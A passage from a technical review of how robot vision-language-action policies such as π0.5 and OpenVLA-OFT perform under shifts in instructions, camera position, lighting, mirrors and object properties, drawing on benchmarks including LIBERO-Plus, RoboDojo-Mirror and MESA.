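On average, π0.5 succeeded in 27% of the 2026 rollouts with moved objects, 60% in new environments and 86% with new object attributes. This order doesn't hold in every suite. On LIBERO-Spatial, a new environment lowered success as much as moved objects did, and on LIBERO-10, new object attributes lowered it slightly more than a new environment did. The jump from 20% to 43.8% on LIBERO-Spatial is far too large to be chance with 500 rollouts, so the model version or the test settings probably differed. Small gaps between scores from different laboratories therefore mean little.

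### What a paraphrase and a changed goal each test

A policy that ignores language would score high on paraphrases and near zero on changed tasks, so the two results are compatible. Suppose a scene contains alphabet soup, butter and a basket, and in training the robot always put the soup in the basket. One test rewords the instruction and another changes the goal. Three imaginary policies, all with perfect control of the arm, would behave as follows.

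| Policy | "Grab the alphabet soup and set it in the basket" | "Pick up the butter and place it in the basket" |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the soup whatever the instruction | Succeeds | Fails |
| Recognises only the exact sentences from training | Fails | Succeeds |
| Understands both sentences | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The two tests check whether a policy behaves the same when its instruction is paraphrased and differently when the goal changes. The first two policies both average 50% but have opposite faults. A good score on paraphrases is therefore evidence of understanding only if the policy also does well when the goal changes. For example, the first section reported that rewording made no difference to π0.5's success rate, but that alone doesn't show that π0.5 understood the new wording.

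*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran both kinds of test on LIBERO tasks. A language model first rewrote the instructions in three ways. For "push the plate to the front of the stove", one version added an irrelevant opening about turning on the burner, another read "make sure the plate ends up at the front of the stove", and the hardest described the plate as a "flat surface used for holding food". Across ten policies, rewriting lowered success by 25.3 percentage points on average, the second-smallest drop among seven kinds of shift.

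To find out why the drop was fairly small, they gave the policies an empty instruction. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on LIBERO-Object and got significantly worse only on the long tasks of LIBERO-10. They then named a different object from the same scene as the target, and success fell almost to zero. In the recorded rollouts, the robot carried out the original task instead. It picked up the alphabet soup when the instruction asked for butter, and in another scene it picked up the butter when the instruction asked for tomato sauce.

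Fei and colleagues' conclusion that the models tend to ignore instructions completely is too strong as a general claim. A policy that ignored language completely would succeed just as often with a rewritten instruction, but these policies' success rates fell by 25 percentage points on average. OpenVLA's fell from 76.5% to 26.8%. The conclusion does fit OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Object, where the model still succeeded in 99.0% of the rewritten tasks.

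The losses also depended on how much the scene revealed about the task. In LIBERO-Goal, the scene is the same for every task, so the robot can identify the task only from the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT's success with rewritten instructions was 53.2% there, and nine of the ten policies did worse on LIBERO-Goal than on LIBERO-Object. This suggests that many policies use the instruction when they need it and otherwise rely on the scene. The result with empty instructions is harder to explain, because without an instruction to identify the task, success on LIBERO-Goal should have collapsed too.

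Scores on LIBERO-Plus have since risen. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) cites overall averages of 85.7% for π0.5 and 83.9% for a newer model, VLANeXt. The best model in the original tests scored 69.6% without training on altered scenes. The newer averages include rewritten instructions but not changed goals, so they don't show whether these models would follow an instruction to do something different.

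Some of the zeros on LIBERO-PRO's changed tasks may come from the test program rather than the policy. Singh and Kanjilal found that the scores depend on which instruction the program passes to the policy. On the public leaderboard, π0.5 averages 0.01 on changed tasks, but it averaged 0.26 in an independent re-evaluation that used the instruction stored with each altered task. If the program passes an instruction about the soup but checks for the butter, even a policy that follows language perfectly will fail. A rate of 26% is still poor, but a policy that never responds to a new goal could not reach it.

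### Have the policies memorised their movements?

Zhou and colleagues drew a broader conclusion, that high LIBERO scores reflect memorised movements and layouts. They based it partly on three patterns in the rollouts:

- When they replaced the target with an unrelated object or removed it, the robot still made the original grasping movement. With alphabet soup in place of the salad dressing, it tried to pick up the soup.
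- When they replaced the instruction with meaningless text such as "xxx", the robot put the salad dressing in the basket as usual.
- When they moved the target, the robot still reached for the place where the target had been in training.

The third pattern is the best evidence for memorisation. A policy that ignored language but located objects properly would still find a moved bottle, so reaching for an empty spot suggests that the policy has tied the movement to a place. In a rollout from June 2026, π0.5 made the same mistake halfway through a task when it grasped the bowl correctly but set it down where the plate used to be. Fei and colleagues also found that several policies lost little performance when extra objects cluttered the scene but a lot when the target itself moved.

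The other two patterns are weaker evidence because neither situation has a clearly correct response. LIBERO's demonstrations all show a person completing a task, so a policy trained on them has no example of stopping because an object is missing or an instruction makes no sense. One would expect such a policy to carry on with the most likely task, whether it has stored a fixed movement or works out each movement from the images. In the second pattern, it may have inferred the task from the scene.

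Another experiment combined two familiar instructions. The model could put the bowl on the stove and could turn on the stove, but it consistently failed when told to do both in sequence. Zhou and colleagues attribute this failure to replayed movements, but a policy that had never learned to switch from one task to another would fail in the same way.

Some results count against pure replay. π0.5 could not have put the cream cheese in the bowl in 98% of attempts after the objects moved if it had only one stored path for the task. When Zhou and colleagues moved objects by increasing distances, OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero beyond 0.2 units in the simulator, while π0.5 still succeeded sometimes at up to 0.4. Fei and colleagues blacked out every camera image, and success collapsed to nearly zero, so the policies needed at least some visual information to act. (Black images are themselves unfamiliar,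 which may account for part of the collapse.)

Memory is not the only possible cause of failure after a move. A policy may locate the bottle correctly but never have learned to reach that part of the table, because the demonstrations covered only a few centimetres around the usual spot. It would then produce a movement close to the nearest one it learned, which would look much like replay to an observer. To tell the two causes apart, researchers would need to examine the policy's internal representation of the bottle's position, or change that representation directly.

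*LIBERO-Pro2.0*, by much the same group as LIBERO-PRO, describes the three patterns again but is more cautious about their cause. It treats them as qualitative observations that do not by themselves establish memorisation as the mechanism, and as a reason to measure systematically how policies respond to changes in objects, instructions and positions. This caution seems right, because the patterns show that behaviour often fails to change when it should, and several internal causes could produce that.

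### Shortcuts in the training data

One such cause is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in training but doesn't determine it. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) divides what a policy observes into task-relevant factors u, such as the instruction and the object's position, and irrelevant factors v, such as the camera viewpoint. When u and v are correlated in the training data, v carries information about the right action, so the policy can learn to act on v.

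Large robot datasets encourage this because they combine many smaller ones. Xing and colleagues studied 27 sub-datasets of Open X-Embodiment, the collection used to pretrain OpenVLA and many other policies. Each had far less visual variety than ordinary image datasets, and they hardly overlapped, which the researchers call fragmentation. If one laboratory films only drawers, always from the left, and another films only cups, always from the right, a policy can infer the task from the camera angle alone.

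For two equally large sub-datasets that share no values of u or v, they derive the strength of this link as

Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4),

where Ī is normalised mutual information, from 0 for no link to 1 for a perfect one, and C adds up the variety of u and of v within each sub-dataset, measured in bits. With one object and one viewpoint per sub-dataset, C is 0 and Ī is 1, so the viewpoint gives the task away completely. With four equally common objects and four equally common viewpoints in each, every one of the four terms is 2 bits, C is 8 and Ī falls to 1/3.

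More variety weakens the link but doesn't remove it, since the viewpoint still identifies which sub-dataset a scene belongs to. Overlap between the sub-datasets can remove it, according to a second result, which gives an upper limit on Ī that falls to zero when both cover exactly the same objects and viewpoints equally often. Both results assume that u and v are independent within each sub-dataset.

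Xing and colleagues tested the theory on LIBERO-Spatial by pairing one range of viewpoints with one set of object positions and a second range with a second set. They then swapped the pairings at test time. Policies trained on narrow, widely separated ranges relied on the viewpoint and failed every time, while those trained on wider or closer ranges sometimes succeeded. But raising the number of viewpoints from two to ten, with a different one for each task, cut MiniVLA's success rate to zero because each viewpoint now identified a task.

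In a more direct experiment on a real arm, the researchers fine-tuned π0 on one object filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B, then asked for the second object from viewpoint A. The robot often went for the first object, and the success rate was 0.2. Adding demonstrations of a third object filmed from both viewpoints raised the success rate to 0.75 and eliminated the shortcut behaviour, although the added data never showed the second object from viewpoint A. Creating artificial images of each scene from the other viewpoint raised the rate from 0.2 to 0.55.

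A policy of this kind can control the arm well and still do the wrong task, so its fault is in how it selects a task, not in having memorised a movement. This account fits Fei and colleagues' soup and butter example especially well. It could also explain failures on moved targets if the shortcut is the object's usual place, since LIBERO's demonstrations of a task barely vary the layout. Xing and colleagues show that shortcuts arise in small, controlled datasets, but acknowledge that they haven't identified which ones policies learn from the full Open X-Embodiment collection.

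### Breaking the link between object and place

Singh and Kanjilal designed RageVLA, a small policy from November 2026, to remove these correlations. They generated 132,610 simulated demonstrations in which nearly every object and fixture is in a new position, and trained the policy with 20 paraphrases of each instruction. A separate vision module gives the policy a list of objects and their positions. RageVLA scored 0.72 overall on LIBERO-PRO, compared with 0.53 for π0.5, the best earlier VLA on the leaderboard. When objects were moved, it succeeded in 94% of rollouts on LIBERO-Object and 53% on LIBERO-Spatial.

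They then ran the kind of direct test that the three patterns lack, shuffling the positions in the object list while leaving the camera images correct. Success on LIBERO-Object fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, although the objects stood in their original places, where a stored movement would still have worked. RageVLA therefore acts on the positions it receives. Its scores are less informative about unfamiliar layouts, because random placement during training can produce the same arrangements that LIBERO-PRO tests.

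Results for other policies from autumn 2026 suggest that following a new goal and finding a moved object are separate abilities. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports 20.4% success on changed tasks, compared with 6.8% for the best baseline. After position swaps, it reports 9.5%, compared with 20.8% for the best baseline. On LIBERO-Goal, the policy in *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) succeeded in 55% of rollouts with changed tasks, compared with 2% for π0.5 on the leaderboard, but after position swaps it succeeded in 37% and π0.5 in 38%.

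## Camera, lighting and reflections

Moving the camera usually does more harm than other visual changes. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, loses 37 percentage points when testers move the camera and five when they change the background. Two test suites help explain such differences. LIBERO-Plus samples thousands of ordinary changes to a scene, while RoboDojo-Mirror only adds mirrors.

### How LIBERO-Plus alters a scene

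Fei and colleagues vary four visual conditions (the camera, light, background and sensor noise), as well as the object layout, the robot's starting posture and the wording of the instruction.

| Shift | What changes |
|---|---|
| Camera | Distance (1.01 to 2 times the original), position on a sphere around the scene (15° to 75° away), or direction (2° to 10°, from the same spot) |
| Light | Colour, direction, strength of highlights, shadows on or off |
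| Background | Walls and room (from 950 textures), or the surface of the table or floor |
| Sensor noise | Motion blur, poor focus, zoom blur, fog or distortion as if through textured glass, each at five strengths |

LIBERO-Plus shifts only the fixed camera that films the whole scene. Many policies also use a camera on the robot's wrist, which LIBERO-Plus leaves in place. It makes all the changes before the rollout begins. A later section covers camera faults that start during a task.

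The researchers generated 500 altered tasks for each shift in each of the four LIBERO suites, 14,000 in total. They removed tasks that all or most of their baseline policies solved, which left 10,030. They then ran OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0-FAST (a version of π0 that encodes actions differently) and UniVLA on each remaining task. A task is level 1 if all four policies solved it, level 2 if three did, and so on up to level 5 if none did.

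A level therefore measures how many of four particular policies failed, not how far the camera moved, so the same 20° move could be level 1 in one scene and level 5 in another. By definition, the average success of those four policies falls from 100% to 0% across the levels in steps of 25 points, so only the results of other policies show whether the levels generalise. When all four fail, the task may be very hard or impossible, for instance because the new view hides the bowl.

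### Success by type of shift

The table shows success rates from the first analysis by Fei and colleagues for six of their ten policies, with the average drop for all ten in the last row.

| Policy | Original | Camera | Light | Background | Noise | Layout | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.4% | 25.3% | 19.3% | 31.6% | 4.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 85.8% | 92.4% | 76.7% | 77.1% | 37.2% |
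| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 68.2% | 92.5% | 51.4% | 72.3% | 43.7% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 79.6% | 78.5% | 79.4% | 70.4% | 6.6% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 66.4% | 73.0% | 67.7% | 75.8% | 70.3% | 24.8% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 59.1% | 80.0% | 25.3% | 34.3% | 50.3% |
| Average drop (points) | – | 62 | 30 | 23 | 40 | 30 | 60 |

Camera moves and new starting postures lowered success rates the most on average, but the policies differ widely. New lighting lowered OpenVLA's success rate by 72 points and OpenVLA-OFT's by only 11. In the tasks based on LIBERO-Spatial, new lighting hurt π0-FAST more than a moved camera did, with success in 37.0% of rollouts compared with 87.2%. The shift detector of Zhu and colleagues, discussed in a later section, flagged every altered camera view but missed more than a quarter of the lighting changes.

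Part of the variation comes from the wrist camera. Without it, OpenVLA-OFT did much worse when a camera moved and when there was sensor noise, but no worse with a new background. When Fei and colleagues blacked out only the scene camera, three policies still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of rollouts. *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for versions of a world-action model with and without a wrist camera. Their nominal success rates differed by five points, but the version without a wrist camera lost nearly 50 points more when the scene camera moved.

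A good camera score on LIBERO-Plus may mean only that a policy can manage with its wrist camera. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by disturbing each camera separately. π0.5 succeeded in 96.9% of nominal rollouts, 74.2% with the scene camera in a new position and 67.4% with the wrist camera twisted and shifted on its mount. For NORA, which uses only the scene camera, the figures were 83.8%, 11.6% and 84.0%. A wrist camera can therefore help a policy cope when the scene camera moves, but the policy then fails more often if the wrist camera itself moves.

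Combined shifts did more harm than their separate effects would suggest. In a further test by Fei and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 57.3% of rollouts with a moved camera and 85.75% with a new background. If the effects were independent, about 49% of rollouts would succeed with both changes (0.573 × 0.8575), but 37.7% did.

### Why a moved camera is different

Suppose a camera looks straight down at a table from a height of one metre. If *c* is the point directly below the camera, an object that appears *u* pixels to the right of the image centre is at

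x = c + ku,

where *k* is the width of table that one pixel covers. In training, *c* is always 0 and *k* is always 2 mm, so the policy can learn to send the gripper to 2*u*. For a mug 50 pixels to the right of centre, it reaches 100 mm to the right, which is correct. The same rule gives these results after a change:

| Change | Mug's position in the image | The gripper goes to | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
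| New tablecloth | 50 pixels | 100 mm | None |
| Camera slides 60 mm to the right | 20 pixels | 40 mm | 60 mm |
| Camera rises to two metres | 25 pixels | 50 mm | 50 mm |

When the tablecloth is new, the policy only has to find the mug in the image, but when the camera has moved, it must also infer the new values of *c* and *k*, for example from where the robot's base appears. A policy that steers by the gap between gripper and mug in the image could handle the sideways camera slide, because both shift by 30 pixels. If the camera circles the table instead, the direction of the gap also changes, and a mug that appears to the right of the gripper may actually be in front of it.

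The world-action model without a wrist camera fits this account. It succeeded in 61.3% of rollouts when the camera turned on the spot, which moves the whole picture together, but in 21.4% when the camera circled the scene and 7.5% when its distance changed. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since LIBERO-Plus turns the camera by at most 10° but moves it around the scene by up to 75°. LIBERO-RIG uses more similar ranges, with turns of up to 25° and moves of up to 50°, and the gap there is smaller. Averaged over eight policies and five severity levels, success was 61% after a turn and 51% after a move, compared with 93% in nominal rollouts.

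The model's predicted video provides more direct evidence. As the camera moved further around the scene, the success rate fell from 53% to 3%, but the quality of the predicted images hardly changed. The model could still predict how the scene would look from the new position, but failed to turn that prediction into the right movements.

### What varied training recovered

To test whether training on altered scenes helps, Fei and colleagues replayed the actions from LIBERO's demonstrations in new versions of the scenes and kept the successful attempts. They then trained OpenVLA-OFT further on these demonstrations, which numbered more than 20,000. The resulting model succeeded 92.8% of the time with a moved camera and 89.3% with sensor noise, compared with 55.6% and 78.6% for a version trained on all four standard suites. The gain was only two or three points for changes in light and background,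 where the standard version already succeeded more than 90% of the time. With new starting postures, which the added data didn't include, the further-trained model succeeded only 30.3% of the time.

The camera result is stronger evidence that the model can fill gaps between training angles than that it can cope with new views, because the training and test angles differed by only 5°. Cui and colleagues tested the same trained model on their own camera changes. It did better than ordinary OpenVLA-OFT when the scene camera turned (86.7% against 70.1%) or moved (78.7% against 59.0%), but no better when the wrist camera shifted (72.3% against 73.0%).

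They also rotated the directions in which the arm carried out its commands, as happens when the camera and arm are badly calibrated. This changes the link between image and movement without changing the image. The extra training gave no benefit here either (66.3% against 67.3%). It had apparently taught the policy to recognise a new viewpoint, but in this test the image shows nothing wrong until the arm moves.

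Varied data can also make a policy worse at the original task. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), adding the LIBERO-Plus camera data raised one VLA's success with moved cameras from 16.8% to 74.7% but lowered its nominal success from 91.1% to 78.7%. Training on pairs of images that show the same moment from two cameras avoided this loss, and the policy reached 79.8% with moved cameras and 93.6% nominal success. Adding a training objective that encourages the same action for both images raised these rates to 87.2% and 94.2%.

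### Do later policies still have the weakness?

The table compares an older policy with newer ones. The figures for X-VLA come from *ΔWAM* (2026), and the rest come from *Flex-π* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

| Policy | Camera | Light | Background | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.4% | 88.7% | 93.3% | 75.8% |
| X-VLA | 23.4% | 88.2% | 96.0% | 62.7% |
| Fast-WAM | 48.4% | 96.6% | 68.5% | 70.1% |
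| π0.5 | 76.0% | 96.9% | 95.9% | 88.9% |
| Qwen-RobotManip | 87.2% | 96.6% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Flex-π (actions only) | 91.6% | 98.0% | 97.4% | 98.1% |

Camera changes are still the hardest of the four visual shifts for every policy here, but for the best ones the gap has shrunk to between six and eleven points. Flex-π is a world-action model that also learns to predict the 3D position of each visible point, which may help it handle new viewpoints, though these results don't isolate the cause. It does worst with new starting postures, at 70.1%.

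Scores differ between laboratories here too, sometimes by more than on LIBERO-PRO. π0's success with moved cameras is 13.8% in the original LIBERO-Plus results but 61.0% in a rerun that *ΔWAM* lists. Fast-WAM's overall score is 51.5% in *ΔWAM* and 70.8% in *Flex-π*. Yan and colleagues found one possible cause, a bug in the released LIBERO-Plus code. In every test that was meant to leave the instruction unchanged, the code added labels from the file name to it, such as identifiers for the camera position. A policy could fail a camera test partly because of this strange text. Yan and colleagues fixed the bug in their own runs, but it isn't clear how much of either difference it explains.

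### Adding mirrors to a scene

A mirror can show a recognisable object where there is nothing to grasp. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RoboDojo-Mirror, a benchmark that tests whether this misleads policies. It uses eight tasks from RoboDojo, including stacking bowls, folding clothes and inserting tubes, chosen partly because leading policies do well on them.

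Each task is run under four conditions: no mirror, one upright mirror at the edge of the table, two upright mirrors at right angles along neighbouring edges, and a tabletop with a reflective finish. The instruction, starting positions, success rule and policy settings stay the same. Four of the five policies are robot models: WALL-OSS (a VLA), VPP2 and Awomo-0.5 (world-action models), and Rex-M1 Preview. The fifth is GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model. Each robot model made 120 attempts per condition, and Astra made 40.

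| Policy | No mirror | One mirror | Two mirrors | Mirrored tabletop | Average drop in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS | 67.5% | 21.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 46.9 (38.3–55.3) |
| VPP2 | 72.5% | 33.3% | 35.0% | 27.5% | 40.6 (34.2–46.9) |
| Awomo-0.5 | 60.8% | 15.8% | 6.7% | 10.0% | 50.0 (42.2–58.1) |
| Rex-M1 Preview | 66.7% | 15.8% | 10.0% | 4.2% | 56.7 (48.3–65.0) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.0% | 62.5% | 52.5% | 47.5% | 10.8 (1.7–20.0) |

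Every policy did worse in every mirror condition, though Astra's drop with one mirror was a single rollout out of 40. The drops again varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. WALL-OSS covered the blocks in every attempt without mirrors and in none with them, but its success at folding clothes fell only from 86.7% to between 60% and 73%.

### Reflection or obstacle?

An upright mirror is also a physical obstacle. Contact doesn't always cause failure, since Astra touched the mirrors in 85% of its rollouts with two mirrors and still succeeded in more than half. To separate the effect of reflections from that of the obstacle, Liu and colleagues replaced the upright mirrors with matte panels of the same shape and position and reran WALL-OSS and Awomo-0.5 from the same starts.

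With two surfaces, WALL-OSS failed with the mirrors but not the panels from 25 starts, and with the panels but not the mirrors from two. For Awomo-0.5, the counts were 42 and three. Liu and colleagues then looked only at starts where the policy had succeeded in the open scene and the arm touched neither the mirrors nor the panels. Among those starts, the counts were 11 and one for WALL-OSS and 20 and two for Awomo-0.5, which is good evidence that the reflections themselves caused failures.

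The evidence is much weaker for a single mirror. WALL-OSS succeeded from 26 of 120 starts with the mirror. With the panel, it succeeded from nine starts that had failed with the mirror and failed from four that had succeeded, which implies 31 successes, or 26%. The same calculation gives the other panel figures in this table.

| Policy | Surfaces | Open scene | Matte | Mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
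| WALL-OSS | One | 67.5% | 26% | 21.7% |
| WALL-OSS | Two | 67.5% | 34% | 15.0% |
| Awomo-0.5 | One | 60.8% | 23% | 15.8% |
| Awomo-0.5 | Two | 60.8% | 39% | 6.7% |

A plain panel therefore accounts for about 42 of the 46 points that WALL-OSS lost with one mirror. Liu and colleagues stress that 50% to 88% of the failures specific to mirrors involved no contact, but with one mirror that means seven of eight failures for WALL-OSS and nine of 13 for Awomo-0.5, a small part of the total loss. The published counts imply that at least ten of WALL-OSS's failures with the panel also involved no contact, so the unfamiliar object probably disrupted the policy through the camera as well as physically obstructing the robot.

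In another experiment, VPP2 had to push a T-shaped block away from a mirror. The block touched the mirror, so the block and its reflection looked like one object. In two of the three arrangements, VPP2 failed all ten attempts with a solid mirror but succeeded in all ten when the simulator let the arm pass through the mirror without removing the reflection. Covering the join between block and reflection with a matte patch made no difference. The solid mirror clearly stopped the arm, but the policy may have kept pushing against the mirror because it was reaching for the reflection.

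The mirrored tabletop adds no obstacle, but it cut VPP2's success on three grasping tasks from 97.8% to 4.4%. In 95.6% of rollouts on the mirrored tabletop, the gripper closed on nothing and lifted, which never happened on the ordinary table. VPP2 was not tested on a new matte tabletop, so some of the drop could come from the surface being unfamiliar rather than reflective. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because new backgrounds had only a mild effect on most policies in LIBERO-Plus, though those were different policies and tasks.

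### From test suites to real rooms

LIBERO-Plus can show which ordinary changes a policy tolerates, which helps in deciding whether to fix a camera firmly in place or add training data from other angles. It can't predict how often a robot will fail in someone's home, because the experimenters chose the mix of changes. For example, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds 85.8% of the time when the lighting changes and 59.7% when the camera moves. If the lighting differs from training on nine days in ten and the camera has moved on the tenth, the expected success rate is about 83%. If both changes are equally common, it is about 73%. Simulated lighting and blur may also differ from what a real camera records.

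Broad sampling can reveal only weaknesses to the changes that someone thought to include, and LIBERO-Plus has no reflections. RoboDojo-Mirror tests reflections closely enough to provide some evidence about the cause of failures, at least for two mirrors. But it has only five layouts per task, and it can't show how common the problem is in real rooms or whether a glass oven door or a steel splashback would have the same effect.

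Liu and colleagues confirmed the problem outside simulation, on a real arm. Over 40 trials per condition, π0.5's success rate fell from 77.5% to 52.5% with an upright mirror and to 27.5% on a mirrored tabletop. Fast-WAM's rate fell from 60% to 30% with the upright mirror and to 10% on the mirrored tabletop. Each policy stacked blocks in eight of ten trials on the ordinary table and in none on the mirrored one.

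## New objects and altered physical properties

Some changes to an object, such as a new shape, are visible in the camera image, while others, such as extra weight, are not apparent until the arm lifts the object. A policy could in principle adjust its grasp to an object's unfamiliar shape before touching it.

Visible changes introduce either a new instance of a familiar type of object, such as a differently shaped peach, or a new category of object that never appeared in the fine-tuning data, such as a beet. Both are larger changes than those in LIBERO-PRO's object tests, which recolour, retexture or resize the objects of a familiar task.

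### New instances and new categories in MESA

In *MESA*, Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026) test the two kinds separately in simulation. They fine-tune each policy on 7,000 demonstrations (100 for each of 70 tasks, such as "put the peach in the basket") and then run it on several test sets.

| Test set | Tasks | What is unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 70 | Only the mix and layout of objects in the scene |
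| Spatial | 10 | The target object starts on the half of the table that it never occupied in training |
| Instance | 20 | A different 3D model of the target object |
| Category | 20 | A new type of object, and in four tasks a new destination (a pot or a baking sheet) |

Another set of tasks combines familiar steps in new ways, such as opening a box, putting an apple in it and closing it again. Each policy attempts every task 50 times, from the same 50 starting scenes as the other policies. Each scene contains enough objects and destinations for several plausible tasks, so the policy can't infer the intended task from the scene alone, as it often can in LIBERO. When Wilcox and colleagues gave π0.5 randomly chosen instructions, its success rate fell substantially.

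The averages for the test sets aren't directly comparable. π0.5 succeeded in 62.8% of in-distribution rollouts and 68.6% of spatial ones, where the objects had been moved, because the ten spatial tasks are easier than average. The in-distribution set includes all the spatial and instance tasks in their familiar form, so the table compares the two forms of the same tasks, using averages calculated from the published rates for each task. PG-FM has the same design as π0 but no robot pretraining, and GR00T-N1.6 is a VLA from NVIDIA.

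| Policy | Familiar half of table | Other half | Familiar instances | New instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 73.0% | 68.6% | 64.7% | 55.4% |
| π0-FAST | 60.0% | 53.6% | 49.6% | 39.1% |
| π0 | 64.6% | 42.2% | 42.9% | 34.0% |
| PG-FM | 40.6% | 35.0% | 29.2% | 22.7% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 46.0% | 23.2% | 23.9% | 22.7% |

Which shift is harder depends on the policy. New positions halved GR00T-N1.6's success rate, while new instances hardly changed it. π0.5 and π0-FAST lost more with new instances. (A diffusion policy trained from scratch succeeded in only about 1% of rollouts, too few for a comparison.)

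The losses from new instances are concentrated in a few objects. π0.5 did slightly better with new peaches than with familiar ones, but a new piece of cheese cut its success at "put the cheese on the plate" from 84% to 28%. With the same cheese, π0-FAST fell from 70% to 12% and π0 from 46% to 2%. The look of the replacement objects may be part of the problem. π0.5 lost about six points on tasks with peaches, squashes and wine bottles, whose new instances come from the same collection as the familiar ones, and about 12 points on tasks with all other objects, whose new instances are AI-generated. In MESA's two-armed version, where every new instance is AI-generated, π0.5 fell from about 72% to 48% on matched tasks.

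### The wrong object or the wrong movement

New object categories lowered success rates far more. π0.5 had a success rate of 26.4%, GR00T-N1.6 14.1%, π0 11.6% and π0-FAST 8.4%. GR00T-N1.6 came second even though it was much weaker than the other three on familiar tasks.

The category tasks have no matched versions, but they aren't harder in structure. Most only require the robot to pick something up and put it down. π0.5 averaged 74% on the 36 familiar tasks that end with an object on or in a tray, plate, bowl, pan, basket or cutting board, and 29% on the 13 category tasks with the same kinds of destination. The new objects are also AI-generated models, but that alone lowered performance by only about 12 points when the category was familiar.

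To find out why the policies fail, Wilcox and colleagues record whether a failed rollout completed some other task in the scene, such as putting an apple in the basket instead of a raspberry. Their language-following rate is

L = S / (S + D),

where S is the share of rollouts that complete the right task and D the share that complete a wrong one. For π0.5, L fell from 87.6% on familiar tasks to 44.1% with new categories. Rearranging the formula gives D = S(1 − L)/L, which for new categories is 0.264 × 0.559/0.441, or about 33%. The same calculation for the other policies gives this table.

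| Policy | Right task, familiar | Wrong task, familiar | Right task, new category | Wrong task, new category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 63% | 9% | 26% | 33% |
| π0-FAST | 47% | 9% | 8% | 22% |
| π0 | 43% | 11% | 12% | 23% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 25% | 10% | 14% | 19% |
| PG-FM | 31% | 8% | 8% | 16% |

With new categories, π0.5 still completed a task in about 60% of rollouts, down from 72%, but more than half the time it was the wrong task. In the two-armed version, it completed the right task in 19% of rollouts and a wrong one in 46%. Wilcox and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is linking words to unfamiliar objects rather than carrying out the movement. Its mistakes on the single arm fit this explanation, since it often confused objects that look alike, such as tomatoes and apples.

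The conclusion is well supported for π0.5 and GR00T-N1.6, but less so for π0 and π0-FAST, which completed any task in only 35% and 30% of rollouts, down from 54% and 56%. When a rollout completes nothing, the robot may have chosen the wrong object, mishandled the right one, or both. MESA also draws its other objects largely from the training tasks, so a robot that puts an apple in the basket has shown that it can handle apples, but not that it could have handled the raspberry.

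Wilcox and colleagues also ran GPT-6.1-Sol, a general-purpose model, on the two-armed robot without any training on the benchmark. It chose target positions for the grippers and succeeded in 41.2% of in-distribution rollouts and 52.4% of those with new object categories. The new-category set has a larger share of simple pick-and-place tasks, but this explains only about four points of the difference. The model was poor at passing objects between hands (26.5%) and at operating boxes and cabinets (13.1%), so its success didn't come from better control. This is consistent with the fine-tuned policies lacking knowledge of what the new words refer to. However, the model wasn't fine-tuned on either set, so no object was new to it in the way that a beet is new to π0.5. It was also too slow for real-time use, typically taking 13 times as long to respond as the robot took to move.

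More varied robot data did not improve success with new object categories. When demonstrations of 736 more tasks were added and the total amount of training was held constant, π0.5's success rate went from 26.4% to 23.0% and π0's from 11.6% to 8.7%. In the two-armed version, GR00T-N1.6 had the highest success rate of the fine-tuned policies on new categories, at 26.1%. A plausible reason is that its vision-language model stays frozen during training, which may preserve more of what it had learned about everyday objects, but GR00T-N1.6 differs from the other policies in many other ways.

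### π0.5 on unseen objects in a second simulator

Another test of π0.5 suggests that poor recovery from small errors also matters. In *Failing Forward*, Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026) trained the model on successful demonstrations in the ManiSkill simulator, then tested it on three tasks with unfamiliar objects or scenes. The table pairs each task with the most similar familiar one.

| Familiar task | Success in 150 rollouts | Unfamiliar task | Success in 75 rollouts |
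|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a peg upright | 70.7% | Lift a cylinder upright (new shape and colour) | 14.7% |
| Stack a red cube on a green one | 71.3% | The same, on a cluttered table | 16.0% |
| Put a can and a banana on a plate | 39.3% | Put a lemon and a strawberry in a bowl (new objects, clutter) | 10.7% |

The three low rates correspond to 11, 12 and 8 successes, so they don't show which change is hardest. Clutter around familiar cubes lowered the success rate about as much as an unseen cylinder did, and the fruit task changes both the objects and the surroundings.

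Zheng and colleagues then added training data in which a motion planner had corrected the policy's failed attempts. Success rose to 53.3% with the cylinder, 41.3% with the cubes and 54.7% with the fruit. On the familiar peg and cube tasks, the same kind of data raised success by only nine and five points. If the corrected attempts came from the familiar tasks, as the training set-up suggests, the policy learned nothing about lemons or cylinders from them. Much of the original drop in success would then have come from small mistakes that the policy couldn't correct.

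### When the first image looks the same

A typical robot gripper holds objects by friction. A finger that presses with force F can support a weight of up to μF, where μ is the coefficient of friction, so two fingers can support up to 2μF. Suppose each finger presses with 5 N on a 0.3 kg object, which weighs 2.9 N. If μ is 0.5, the grip can support 5 N and the object stays in place. If the object is greasy and μ is 0.25, the grip can support only 2.5 N and the object slips, although the robot's first image is the same in both cases.

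| Change, with the same 5 N from each finger | Weight | Grip can hold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 N | 5 N | Held |
| Friction falls to 0.25 | 2.9 N | 2.5 N | Slips |
| Mass doubles | 5.9 N | 5 N | Slips |
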